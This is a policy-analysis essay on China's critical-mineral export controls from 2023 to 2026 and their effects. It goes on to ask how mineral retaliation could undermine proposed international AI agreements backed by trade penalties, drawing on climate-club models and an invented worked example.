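On 22 April 2025 the Korea Economic Daily reported that China had sent official letters to at least two South Korean makers of power transformers, telling them to stop selling equipment that contained Chinese heavy rare earths to the American military or its contractors and warning of unspecified penalties (KED Global, *China bans export of Korean goods containing its rare earth metals*, 2025). An unnamed Korean official said that companies making batteries, displays, electric vehicles, aircraft parts and medical devices had received the same letter.

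The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, and nobody has published any of the letters. The newspaper first named MOFCOM as the sender, then corrected this to the "Chinese government". Free Malaysia Today's *China asks S. Korea not to ship products using rare earths* (2025) reports that South Korea's industry ministry said the next day it had been unable to confirm that any company had received an official letter, and that MOFCOM did not answer questions.

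The report is still plausible. The letters would only have reminded the companies of MOFCOM's December 2024 notice, which already covered American military users and foreign resellers. They came less than three weeks after the rare-earth licensing rules, during the tariff war. The same week, China warned other countries not to make trade deals with the United States at China's expense.

South Korea was not among the countries that limited exports of chipmaking tools in 2023, so it had no such policy to reverse, and its government announced no change in response to the letters. It is not known whether the transformer makers stopped selling to American military contractors. South Korea said in April 2025 that it had more than six months' stock of some of the restricted rare earths, including dysprosium, which gave companies some time to decide whether to comply. Almost all of China's exports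 of dysprosium oxide later went to South Korea. China may have been rewarding companies that complied, or favouring a country that had stayed out of the chip-tool limits, but Korean buyers may simply have obtained their licences first.

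## What made some controls hurt more than others

The controls that raised prices most won no concessions. Antimony in Europe peaked at more than five times its January 2023 price, and gallium also became far more expensive, but the United States gave up nothing to bring either price down. The rare-earth licences of April 2025 disrupted magnet exports for only about two months, but by early July Washington had lifted its limits on chip-design software. The table compares the cases.

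| Control | Trigger | Instrument | Target | Leakage | Effect on price or output | What the other side conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium, August 2023 | Dutch and American chip restrictions | Licences | All countries on paper; the US and the Netherlands cut off in practice | Resale by refiners and traders elsewhere | European prices up by as much as 365% and 400% | Nothing visible |
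| Graphite, December 2023 | Unclear; a new American chip rule came three days before the announcement | Licences, granted freely | All countries; India lost natural graphite | Little reason for any | European price up about 15%, then back down | Nothing visible |
| Antimony, September 2024 | Unclear | Licences | All countries; the US and most of Europe cut off | Large, through Thailand and Mexico | European price up 437% on January 2023, partly before the licences | Nothing visible |
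| Sales ban, December 2024 | American chip package of the day before | Ban | The US | Large for gallium and antimony, small for germanium metal | Higher prices; germanium metal imports down by two-thirds | Nothing at the time |
| Seven rare earths and magnets, April 2025 | American tariffs | Licences, granted slowly | All countries | None known on a large scale | Magnet exports down by about three-quarters by May; car plants stopped | End of the limits on chip-design software, ethane and jet engines |
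| Rules for foreign-made goods and others, October 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Licences | All countries | Untested | Almost none, since most clauses never took effect | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule |
| Japan, January 2026 | Takaichi's remark on Taiwan | Ban on military uses, and shipments stopped | Japan | Unknown | No dysprosium or terbium from January to July | Nothing |
| 14 EU organisations, July 2026 | EU sanctions on Chinese firms | Ban | Named organisations | Unknown | One German supplier close to shutting down | Reportedly, one Chinese firm off the EU's list |

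### Which factors mattered

China must refine a large share of a mineral for its export controls to hurt, but that share does not explain why some controls hurt more than others. China dominates battery-grade graphite as completely as gallium, yet requiring licences for graphite exports barely moved prices. It is much less dominant in antimony, yet antimony's price rose the most. Much depends on how many licences MOFCOM grants.

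China's share of supply predicts which minerals it will control better than it predicts how much the controls will hurt. In February 2024 Trivium China ranked 12 minerals by how much China's rivals need them, how far China dominates supply and how little a restriction would hurt Chinese industry. Three were already under control. Of the other nine, China has since restricted five: tungsten, rare earths, indium, antimony and bismuth. It has not restricted copper, and Wachtmeister suggests that China may be saving it for a more serious confrontation because so many industries use it in bulk.

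A shortage takes longer to affect buyers who hold larger stocks. Buyers had four to six weeks to stock up before the earlier licence requirements took effect, but the rare-earth requirements came without warning. Magnets are also harder to stockpile than metal, since manufacturers usually order them in a particular shape and grade for a particular motor. European car-parts plants were closing within two months of the rare-earth requirements.

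Substitutes hardly help in a shortage that short. The optics company that halved its use of germanium needed 18 months to redesign its products. A carmaker can use motors with less dysprosium, or none, but must design and test them first. Substitution therefore does more to shorten a control's effect than to reduce the harm in the first weeks.

The biggest difference between gallium and rare earths is probably how directly a shortage stops a factory. Gallium goes into a wafer, then a chip, then a circuit board, then a radar or a phone. Several of the companies involved hold inventory, and many are in Taiwan or Japan. A shortage therefore takes months to reach an American assembly line and may show up first in another country's statistics. A rare-earth magnet goes into a motor or a braking system, and a car cannot leave the plant without it. When Ford stopped work in Chicago, members of Congress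 heard about it within weeks.

Controls hurt more when China also restricted sales to other countries, because goods pass easily through third countries when only one country is under a ban. The December 2024 ban on sales to the United States left Chinese metal flowing to Japan, Germany and Thailand, whose traders could sell it to Americans at a profit. In April 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) slowed magnet exports to all countries, so few foreign buyers had any to spare. The countries that supply the United States with germanium also had less to spare, because China had cut its sales to them too.

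The table covers only eight cases, and the US government changed partway through them. Every American concession came from the Trump administration, which, unlike the Biden administration, was willing to bargain over export controls. The same magnet shortage might have won China nothing in 2023. What China demands also matters. Japan has lost its Chinese dysprosium and terbium, a heavier loss than most of the others in the table, but to end the dispute Takaichi would have to retract a statement about Japan's security. The United States only had to withdraw measures it had introduced weeks earlier.

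### Why cheap inputs do damage beyond their price

The IEA estimates that rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car. If rare-earth prices tripled, a car would cost only 0.1% more. That is $40 on a $40,000 car, which implies that the car contains about $20 worth of rare earths.

A carmaker would pay ten times as much for that $20 of metal rather than lose the sale of a $40,000 car while still paying its workers. Every other buyer would do the same, so a shortage pushes the price up a long way before anyone uses less. If no metal is available at all, the loss is the value of the production that stops, regardless of the metal's price. Lost output also accounted for almost all of the damage in the USGS model of a gallium cut-off.

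The rare-earth market is worth about $6 billion a year, according to a Bank of America estimate reported by the website Freedom Bunker. The IEA estimates that $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China depends on rare earths, more than a thousand times as much. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* attributes over $3 trillion of that to the car industry. For battery-grade graphite, the equivalent figure is a little over $300 billion.

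These figures measure exposure, and the likely losses are much smaller. The $6.5 trillion is the value of output that would be at risk if China fully applied its October 2025 rules. In the 2025 shortage, higher magnet exports in later months made up part of the shortfall.

Low prices also make stockpiling cheap. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could hold a year's supply of the magnet rare earths they import from risky sources for a net cost of about $200 million. Covering 11 high-risk materials would cost less than $900 million a year. Private companies had little reason to do this before 2023, since large stocks would have raised their costs above those of competitors who bought Chinese metal as needed.

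### The 2010 dispute with Japan

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, called the Senkaku in Japan and the Diaoyu in China. Japan arrested the captain. About two weeks later The New York Times reported that Chinese customs officials were blocking rare-earth shipments to Japan. The Chinese government denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the captain within days of the report, and by late November trade was returning to normal.

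China had separately cut its export quotas for the whole world in July 2010, leaving that year's total about 40% below 2009's. The two events are easy to confuse, and the quota cut probably did more to raise prices, which climbed steeply until the summer of 2011.

Later research has cast doubt on the embargo. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in 2013 that Japanese port data showed no uniform fall in imports from China after the collision. The trade economists Simon Evenett and Johannes Fritz re-examined Japanese import records in 2023 and also found little sign of a government ban. Traders did report delays at Chinese ports, so some local officials may have held up cargoes, with or without instructions. Either way, the captain's release is poor evidence that mineral pressure works, because China had also broken off high-level contacts and detained four Japanese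 citizens.

Japan nevertheless acted as if the embargo had been real. Its government set aside about 100 billion yen for recycling, substitutes and new sources of supply. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company that is now the main rare-earth producer outside China. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. The IEA credits policies that Japan developed with its industries with cutting total rare-earth demand by 30% from its 2010 level.

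The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export quotas at the World Trade Organization in 2012. China argued that it was conserving resources and protecting the environment. In 2014 the WTO's judges ruled against its quotas and export duties on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, and China abolished them in 2015. The case was about restrictions on exports to all countries and did not settle whether China had embargoed Japan.

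A similar case today would be harder to win. China now justifies its licences on national security grounds, for which WTO rules make an exception, and the WTO has had no working appeal body since 2019.

The new suppliers suffered when China's restrictions eased. Prices collapsed after 2011, and Molycorp, which had reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California during the boom, filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Lynas survived with Japanese help. Japan's effort also left a gap in heavy rare earths, so in October 2026, 16 years after the collision, Japan was reportedly asking Washington for help with yttrium.

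### Supply outside China since 2025

Governments have tried to prevent another bankruptcy like Molycorp's by guaranteeing prices. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, and to guarantee the company at least $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. If the market price is lower, the government pays the difference. Skillings, a mining publication, describes the deal as part of a wider American willingness to combine loans, shareholdings, purchase agreements and price support.

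The guarantee is meant to protect the company from cheap Chinese supply, which has forced competitors to close before. Between 2005 and 2015 Chinese output of low-purity gallium rose from 22 to 444 tonnes a year, driving out producers in Europe and Kazakhstan, according to the Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* (2026).

Governments are also building stockpiles. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Looking to Buy $1 Billion in Critical Minerals, FT Says* (2025) reported that the Pentagon was planning purchases within months of the magnet shortage, and in February 2026 Trump announced a $12 billion stockpiling plan, according to Industrial Info's *IEA Global Critical Minerals Risks Became Realities in 2025*. Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public money to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but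 the IEA warns that they have paid out considerably less than they promised. Total investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025.

Gallium could become available outside China fairly soon, because the amounts are small. The Payne Institute lists planned capacity of 180 tonnes a year in Germany, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan and India, slightly more than China's net exports of 159 tonnes in 2022. But 60 of those tonnes depend on a German plant whose restart, announced in 2021, had not happened when the institute wrote in February 2026.

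Germanium has fewer supply projects. Korea Zinc plans to produce about 10 tonnes a year from 2028, compared with China's net exports of 35 tonnes in 2022. Zinc refineries in the G7 countries could in theory yield 115 tonnes, but the fees that zinc smelters earn for processing ore have turned negative. If smelters outside China close, the germanium they could supply will be lost.

IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) reports that China's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. It projects a fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. Rare-earth projects have often been late, so 70% is better read as an optimistic estimate.

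The agency expects demand outside China for the four magnet rare earths (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium) to grow by half by 2035. The next table shows where it expects the worst shortfall. It lists how much of that demand existing plants and their planned expansions could meet, and what all projects announced by early 2026 would produce.

| Stage | Share of 2035 demand outside China met by existing plants and their expansions | Output in 2035 with all announced projects (rare-earth content) |
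|---|---|---|
| Mining | About 50% | Over 50,000 t |
| Refining | About 25% | Under 40,000 t |
| Metals, alloys and magnets | Well below 20% for magnets | About 18,000 t |

Much of the ore from new mines would therefore still have to go to China to become magnets. Closing the gap would take about $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it for refining and about a third for magnets. Access to technology is another obstacle. Grain boundary diffusion, an important way of making magnets resist heat, depends on heavily patented technology. Only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

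### The ten-month claim and the Pentagon's waivers

On 17 November 2026, two days before he was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters in Manila that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within ten months. "Everything that we need we'll have in 10 months," he said (McLaughlin, 2026, *Trump Says US Rare Earths Production Will Match China's Within 10 Months*). The German news agency dpa-AFX noted in *Holen China in zehn Monaten ein* (2026) that he did not explain what he meant or say which countries' output he was counting.

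If Trump meant mining when he said US rare earth output would match China's within 10 months, the claim is far off. China mined 270,000 tonnes in 2025 and the United States about 50,000, according to USGS figures cited in 观察者网's *特朗普声称：美稀土产量将在10个月内追平中国* (2026). US output grew by 12% that year, and at that rate it would take about 15 years to reach China's 2025 level.

If he meant that the United States would be able to supply itself, magnets are the better test. American demand for neodymium magnets was about 48,000 tonnes in 2025, and domestic producers supplied 300 tonnes, according to consultants' figures in The Oregon Group's *US suppliers not ready for Pentagon's 2027 ban on China-sourced magnets*. The demand figure is several times larger than direct magnet imports, so it probably includes magnets inside finished goods. MP Materials, Vulcan Elements and USA Rare Earth each plan 10,000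 tonnes of annual capacity. Together, their plants could cover about 60% of that demand once they are built and running at full capacity.

Jack Lifton of the Critical Minerals Institute in Toronto thinks the United States would struggle to match China even in ten years, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Says US Will Catch China On Rare Earth Mineral Production* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report. Trump's claim that the US will catch up may have been aimed mainly at Xi, since a president about to negotiate over mineral supplies has good reason to say that he will soon not need them.

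The US government has been planning for a longer dependence. A 2018 law forbids the Pentagon to buy certain sensitive materials from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but officials have granted waivers. On 20 July 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14415, which limits the waivers from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A contractor seeking a waiver must document that it has exhausted every effort to find a permitted source and commit to a strict timetable for finding one. The order also gives the Pentagon six months to write rules requiring contractors to trace every component back to its raw materials.

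In early December Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials had told major contractors they would still grant waivers in urgent cases after 1 January. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah, which carried it in Arabic. Suppliers had warned that they could not deliver missiles, ammunition and engines needed for the conflict in Iran using only American and allied materials. The Pentagon had asked for looser wording when the White House drafted the order, but the White House refused. An official told Bloomberg that the department remained committed to reducing its dependence and that the order allowed narrow, case-by-case exceptions.

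This was less of a reversal than it seemed, because two days after Trump signed the order, a Pentagon official had already said the department wanted to hear from companies with a genuine gap and a plan to close it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon willing to work with industry over critical mineral EO concerns* (2026). But shares in MP Materials and USA Rare Earth fell by as much as 9% and 10%, respectively, on the news. New plants need customers who cannot go back to Chinese suppliers, and each waiver lets a customer go back.

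The waivers also reveal a weakness in China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users. Contractors who need permission to keep using Chinese materials must still be getting them, perhaps through civilian suppliers, from old stocks or in components that China does not control.

China's pause on its October 2025 rules expires nine days after the Pentagon's deadline. By then Congress may have passed the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools, which lawmakers have attached to the annual defence bill. According to Freedom Bunker, Goldman Sachs economists think strict enforcement of the act could lead China to restrict exports of rare earths and other products again.

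### What the controls cost China

Lost sales have cost China little. Its revenue from raw gallium and antimony fell steeply, but both markets are tiny. Even the loss of five percentage points of rare-earth refining share comes to about $300 million a year, a very rough estimate based on a $6 billion market. Some of that loss would have happened anyway, since companies had begun building refineries in Malaysia and the United States before April 2025.

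Chinese refiners bear most of this cost, because they have to sell in China the metal they aren't allowed to export. In spring 2026 gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. Chinese chip and magnet makers benefit from the lower prices.

The price gap also makes smuggling profitable. A tonne of yttrium oxide is worth over $1.1 million more in Europe than in China, and it would fit in the back of a van. As long as the gap lasts, China's police and customs service will have to keep up the anti-smuggling campaign they began in May 2025, and each new restriction adds to the goods they must monitor.

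New competitors could hurt China more than any other consequence of its controls, but probably not for years. China's controls on refining technology and equipment help delay them, as do low Chinese prices, which make rival plants unprofitable without subsidies. The magnet shortage won China its concession within three months, whereas the IEA expects China to be refining most of the world's rare earths in 2035. China therefore has little reason to hold back for fear of competitors, unless the price guarantees and stockpiles last longer than those introduced after 2010.

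## How retaliation changes an AI agreement backed by trade penalties

Researchers have proposed several international agreements on AI whose members would restrict trade with non-members. The proposals assume that a non-member will join once the restrictions harm it more than joining would. A country with China's control over gallium and magnet supplies can instead make the restrictions expensive for the members and wait for them to give up. Economists have studied the same problem in climate agreements, where the usual penalty is a tariff, and some of their findings also apply to chips and minerals.

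### What researchers have proposed

One of the most detailed designs appeared in August 2023, the month China's first gallium and germanium licences took effect. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries that adopted agreed safety rules and showed they could enforce them. Each government would regulate its own companies. The rules might require a licence to develop any model whose training takes more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps), or to run a data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.

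Certified countries would refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries, and would allow imports of AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified. An uncertified country with an AI industry would therefore lose foreign customers as well as hardware. Trager and colleagues borrowed the idea from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering rules, where the Financial Action Task Force, an international body, publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

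They also tried to solve an old problem with sanctions, which is that every government would rather leave the cost of punishing another country to others. In the strict version of their plan, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate, so a government that kept trading with an outsider would lose its own access to the members' markets. But they warned that if a country with a large market left this stricter agreement, others might follow, and the agreement might weaken or collapse.

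The import rule would be much harder to apply than the chip rule. A customs officer would need to know whether a foreign manufacturer had used an uncertified model to design a car part. China's October 2025 rules depended on something simpler, the value of the dysprosium in a motor, and lawyers still could not tell how to calculate it. The import rule would also cover more trade each year as companies everywhere adopt AI, so it would increasingly hurt non-members and cost members more too.

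Proposals from 2025 concentrate on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would restrict non-participants' access to the most advanced AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations that would set the terms of export controls on AI chips. National agencies would grant or refuse licences based on the chip type, buyer and intended use, and could cap how many chips each buyer may have.

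The harshest penalties are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. By default, members would refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the tools for making them. They would need permission to sell non-members other chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which include many ordinary processors. Non-members could still rent AI chips in members' monitored data centres, though Scher and colleagues suggest cutting off that access too if necessary.

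If there were credible evidence that any country was working towards superintelligence, members would normally start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes.

Members promise not to answer Protective Actions with "reprisals or sanctions", but this would do little to prevent mineral retaliation. The promise binds only members, and its wording covers only Protective Actions, which come after steps such as trade restrictions. A member under trade sanctions could therefore argue that it was free to retaliate.

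Scher and colleagues avoid the worst version of the problem by making China a founder, so the country most able to retaliate would start as a member. But the United States and China would be the first two members of the agreement's governing council, which acts only by consensus, so the council could not find China in breach or call for sanctions against it without China's agreement. Other members that wanted to penalize China would have to act on their own, and China could then cut off their mineral supplies. Scher and colleagues accept that countries with large economies or armed forces will join only if it suits their security and economic interests.

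None of these proposals is in force. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports no deadlines, common risk limits or trade penalties.

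The closest existing parallels to an AI agreement backed by trade penalties are two American measures, BIS's threat to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules and the proposed MATCH Act. In both cases, the United States is pressing other countries to follow its rules without offering them membership in a shared agreement.

### The climate club

The economic argument for such penalties comes largely from work on climate change. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) attributed countries' failure to agree on deep emissions cuts to free-riding, meaning that a country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes any itself.

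If a country produces a tenth of the world's output, suffers a tenth of the damage from climate change and considers only its own interests, it will tax carbon at a tenth of the damage that each tonne does to the world. In a world of ten such countries, the average carbon price would be 10% of the efficient level. When countries differ in size, the average as a fraction of the efficient level is the sum of the squares of their shares of world output, which is about 12% for the real world economy.

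Voluntary agreements hardly improve on this. *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) shows why, using a model in which each unit of emissions cut brings every country the same benefit, *b*. Cutting *q* units costs a country ½*cq*², where *c* sets how quickly the cost rises. A country acting alone cuts *b*/*c*, while a member of a group of *k* countries counts the benefit to all of them and cuts *k* times as much. If one member leaves, the others cut a little less, and the leaver saves most of its costs. The net advantage of staying is (*b*²/*c*) × (*k* − 1)(3 − *k*)/2. This is positive for two countries, zero for three and negative for any larger group, so an agreement among four or more collapses.

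Nordhaus proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, say $25 a tonne, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the goods' carbon content. The tariff is meant to make staying out more expensive than joining. In his calculations, a fairly low tariff brought in most countries as long as the agreed carbon price was no more than about $50 a tonne. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. Researchers credit its trade measures with helping to secure full participation.

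A country has a stronger reason to stay out of an AI agreement than out of a climate treaty. It would save money either way, but by staying out of the AI agreement it may also overtake the members in a technology with military uses.

One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves. Tariffs meet this condition well because foreign sellers often lower their prices to keep customers, so a large importer can profit from a small tariff. Members that ban chip exports lose sales and collect no revenue, so a ban meets the condition poorly.

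Hagen and Schneider point out that Nordhaus also assumed outsiders would not retaliate, since the treaty would prohibit it. But a country outside the treaty is not bound by its rules.

### What happens in the models when outsiders retaliate

In *The Strategic Value of Carbon Tariffs* (2013), Böhringer, Carbone and Rutherford used a computer model of world trade to calculate what each region would gain or lose under more than 700 combinations of policies. In the model, a coalition of rich countries, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, aims to cut world emissions by about 10% and decides whether to tax the carbon in imports of steel, chemicals and similar goods. Each of six outside regions can then cut its own emissions, retaliate with a tariff or do nothing. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no country could do better by changing only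 its own choice.

Böhringer and colleagues found only one equilibrium. In it, the coalition imposes its tariffs, China and Russia agree to cut emissions, and India and three groups of smaller economies retaliate. The cuts cost the world 0.19% of its income, compared with 0.41% if the coalition makes all the cuts without using tariffs. China loses 0.25% of its income, and would lose a further 0.06 percentage points if it retaliated instead. It would have been better off without the tariff threat, because it loses only 0.16% when the coalition makes the cuts alone. In the version published in 2016, Böhringer and colleagues conclude that the tariffs are a credible and effective threat.

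Two features of the model make this result less reassuring for an AI agreement. First, world emissions fall by the same amount in every case, so when China joins and cuts more, the rich countries cut less and have more money to buy Chinese goods. That is part of why China joins. An AI agreement has no fixed total to divide, so existing members would have to keep all their limits when a new country joined.

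Retaliation in the model is mild. A country outside the coalition can tax only the same kinds of goods the coalition taxes, at a rate that raises as much revenue as the coalition's tariff. This resembles what the World Trade Organization allows in a dispute, but is far weaker than refusing to sell a material that factories cannot do without.

Stronger retaliation can reverse the result. In 2017, after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, Böhringer and Rutherford asked whether carbon tariffs could bring it back. They allowed retaliation across all imported goods and found that the threat was not credible. A tariff war with China and Europe might well have cost the United States more than complying with the agreement. But the penalty needed China's participation, and China would have done better to let the United States leave than to fight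 the tariff war.

Hagen and Schneider studied how retaliation affects the size of an agreement. Suppose a small tariff earns the country that imposes it β from each partner it taxes and costs each partner a larger amount, ζ. Two countries that tax each other each lose ζ − β. In a world of *N* similar countries with *k* members, each member is in a tariff war with the *N* − *k* outsiders. If it left, it would be in a tariff war with the *k* − 1 remaining members instead. The tariffs give it a reason to stay only if *N* − *k* < *k* − 1, or *k* > (*N* + 1)/2. In a world of 15 countries, tariffs encourage members to stay if there are nine or more of them and to leave if there are seven or fewer.

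They then tested the idea on a model of the real economy with 15 regions of different sizes. They calculated the effects of all 32,767 possible coalitions, with tariffs from 1% to 10% and several estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon. With a 2% tariff and damage of $25 a tonne, a large economy that started a club alone would gain if nobody retaliated. If the outsiders retaliated, it would lose between about $10 billion (for the United States) and $30 billion (for China). But if every region was already a member, the threat of tariffs still gave the largest economies good reason to stay, even though a country that left could retaliate.

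Retaliation therefore creates two stable outcomes, a large club and no club. Penalties are better at keeping countries in an agreement than at getting one started. Hagen and Schneider add in a summary of their 2021 article that a climate club that uses trade sanctions needs both Europe and the United States, and that the sanctions can cause large economic losses even when they enlarge the club. Their follow-up paper is *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions* (2022).

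The threshold of just over half applies only when all countries can hurt each other equally, which is not the case with minerals. More generally, a country will stay if the members could do it more harm than the outsiders could. China makes nearly all the world's permanent magnets, so a country with many car factories and few AI companies might see China, as an outsider, as a greater threat than a dozen members. The same country might judge differently if its economy depended on advanced chips. The number of members, or even their combined GDP, is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI agreement could withstand Chinese retaliation.

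### A worked example

The models deal with tariffs, so a small example may show the effect of withholding minerals more clearly. The numbers are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

Suppose a group of countries with an AI agreement refuses to sell advanced chips to a non-member. The non-member would lose 40 by following the agreement's rules, through slower AI progress and the burden of inspections, and 60 by going without the chips. Joining leaves it 20 better off, so it joins if it believes the penalty will last.

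The members cannot see these figures. They believe the penalty has a 0.5 chance of working, and they would gain 50 if the non-member joined, mostly through lower risk. Their expected gain of 25 exceeds the 10 that the penalty costs them in lost chip sales, so they keep it in place.

Now suppose the non-member stops exporting a mineral that the members' factories need, which costs the members 30. Their total cost rises to 40, more than the 25 they expect to gain, so they drop the penalty. If they had stockpiled enough of the mineral to reduce the damage to 10, their total cost would be 20 and they would keep the penalty.

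| | Expected gain | Cost of the penalty | Damage from retaliation | Total cost | Members' decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation | 25 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Keep the penalty |
| Retaliation, no stocks | 25 | 10 | 30 | 40 | Drop it |
| Retaliation, with stocks | 25 | 10 | 10 | 20 | Keep it |

The members keep the penalty as long as the damage from retaliation is less than their expected gain minus the cost of the penalty, which here is 25 − 10, or 15. In general, the threshold is *pG* − *C*, where *p* is the chance that the penalty works, *G* is the gain if it does and *C* is the cost of imposing it. The non-member's own losses are not in this formula, so doubling them from 60 to 120 could change the members' decision only if it made them think the penalty was more likely to work.

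Retaliation must also be worthwhile for the non-member. Suppose it loses 5 in mineral sales by retaliating, and the 60 it loses from the chip ban builds up evenly over a year. If the members give up after three months, the non-member has lost 15 from the ban and 5 from its own retaliation, half of the 40 it would have lost by complying. Retaliation would be worse than complying only if the members held out for more than seven months. In the 2025 magnet dispute, the United States made its concession after about three months.

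The members' estimate of a 0.5 chance that the non-member gives in can also change, because the non-member is more likely to give in if it expects the members to hold out. With a chance of 0.9, the threshold rises to 35 and the members can bear the full damage of 30. With a chance of 0.3, it falls to 5 and they stop, even if they have stocks. Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling, and a government that has backed down once will find it harder to convince others that it will hold out next time.

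The example so far has treated the members as a single actor. Suppose instead that there are five members, and that each gains 10 if the non-member joins and pays 2 for the penalty. Each expects to gain 5, so after paying for the penalty, each can bear up to 3 in damage from retaliation. If the group's stockpiles limit the total damage to 10 and the members share it equally, each loses 2 to retaliation and all five keep the penalty.

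If the non-member cuts off just one member, that country bears all the damage. Its losses total 12 against an expected gain of 5, so it drops out, although the group would still do better by continuing. The non-member inflicts damage of 10, but anything over 3 would have been enough, a fifth of what it would take to make the whole group give up. The other four gain enough to cover the victim's losses, but nothing in the example obliges them to.

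The loss of one member may end the whole policy. If that member was the only maker of an essential chipmaking tool, the non-member can now buy the tool and make its own chips. If the chance of the penalty working falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the remaining four members each expect to gain 1 and lose 2, so they stop enforcing it too. This is one way the cascade that Trager and colleagues warned about could begin. China's treatment of the German coatings company Sindlhauser shows that it can target a single victim.

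### What the example leaves out

The members treat the dispute as if it were their only one. A real government would consider how backing down would affect its reputation. In the second row of the table, the members expect to lose 15 by holding out, but they might accept that loss if backing down would invite retaliation whenever they tried to enforce anything. The non-member also has to think ahead, because buyers will be better prepared for its next threat.

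Disputes between trading partners also go on for years. Nordhaus notes that repeated interaction allows many outcomes, including full cooperation if governments care enough about the future, but that cooperation is hard to sustain among many countries. Sesmero and Evans review this literature in *The potential of trade sanctions to overcome the small coalition paradox* and find that little is known about trade sanctions when countries interact repeatedly.

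The numbers in the example would also change over time. As the members' stocks ran out, their damage could rise from 10 in the first year to 30 in the second. The members might open new refineries, and the non-member might learn to make better chips, which would reduce the 60 it loses from the ban. The outcome of a long dispute would then depend on which side replaced its missing supplies first.

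Another simplification is that a government weighs all gains and losses equally. The benefit of a safer AI industry is spread across the whole population and may never be visible, because it consists of accidents that do not happen. A magnet shortage closes factories in particular towns, and their owners and workers complain at once. Members might therefore give up at damage well below 15.

Beliefs about security could matter more than any of this. Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A government that shared this view might value the non-member's participation at 1,000 instead of 50, which would raise the threshold to 490, and no mineral shortage would change its mind. But a non-member that thinks advanced AI will decide its military position might value its loss from complying at 500, and a loss of 60 from a chip ban would not persuade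 it to comply. Japan's refusal to back down over Taiwan, despite the loss of Chinese minerals, shows that a government may accept such losses when it sees its security at stake.

Trade penalties and retaliation are therefore most likely to decide the outcome when both sides care about AI risk but not enough to accept serious economic losses. That may describe most governments today. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

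## Ways to design AI agreements around retaliation

Some writers on chip controls and economic coercion conclude from the mineral disputes that no trade penalty can force China into an agreement. Others expect penalties to become credible once the countries imposing them have other mineral suppliers. A few see mutual dependence as useful, because the United States and China could each cut the other off for breaking a promise.

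### Is China too strong to penalise?

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks the United States overestimated its leverage. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (2025), he described the American plan to control AI development worldwide through chips as "in tatters". The economist Adam Posen had argued in April 2025 that China has "escalation dominance", meaning it can answer any American economic weapon with a stronger one.

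Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, offers a more general explanation in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Following the scholar William Norris, Andrade lists three conditions for economic pressure to work. The country applying it must need the trade less than the target does, the target must have nowhere else to buy, and the concession demanded must be small enough for the target to accept. In Andrade's view, American tariffs and export controls against China met none of them.

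The best evidence for this view is that the United States retreated in 2025 on its chip-design software restrictions and the Affiliates Rule. Rhodium Group also saw the return of Nvidia's H20 chip as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure works, although the H20 was probably not one of the agreed terms.

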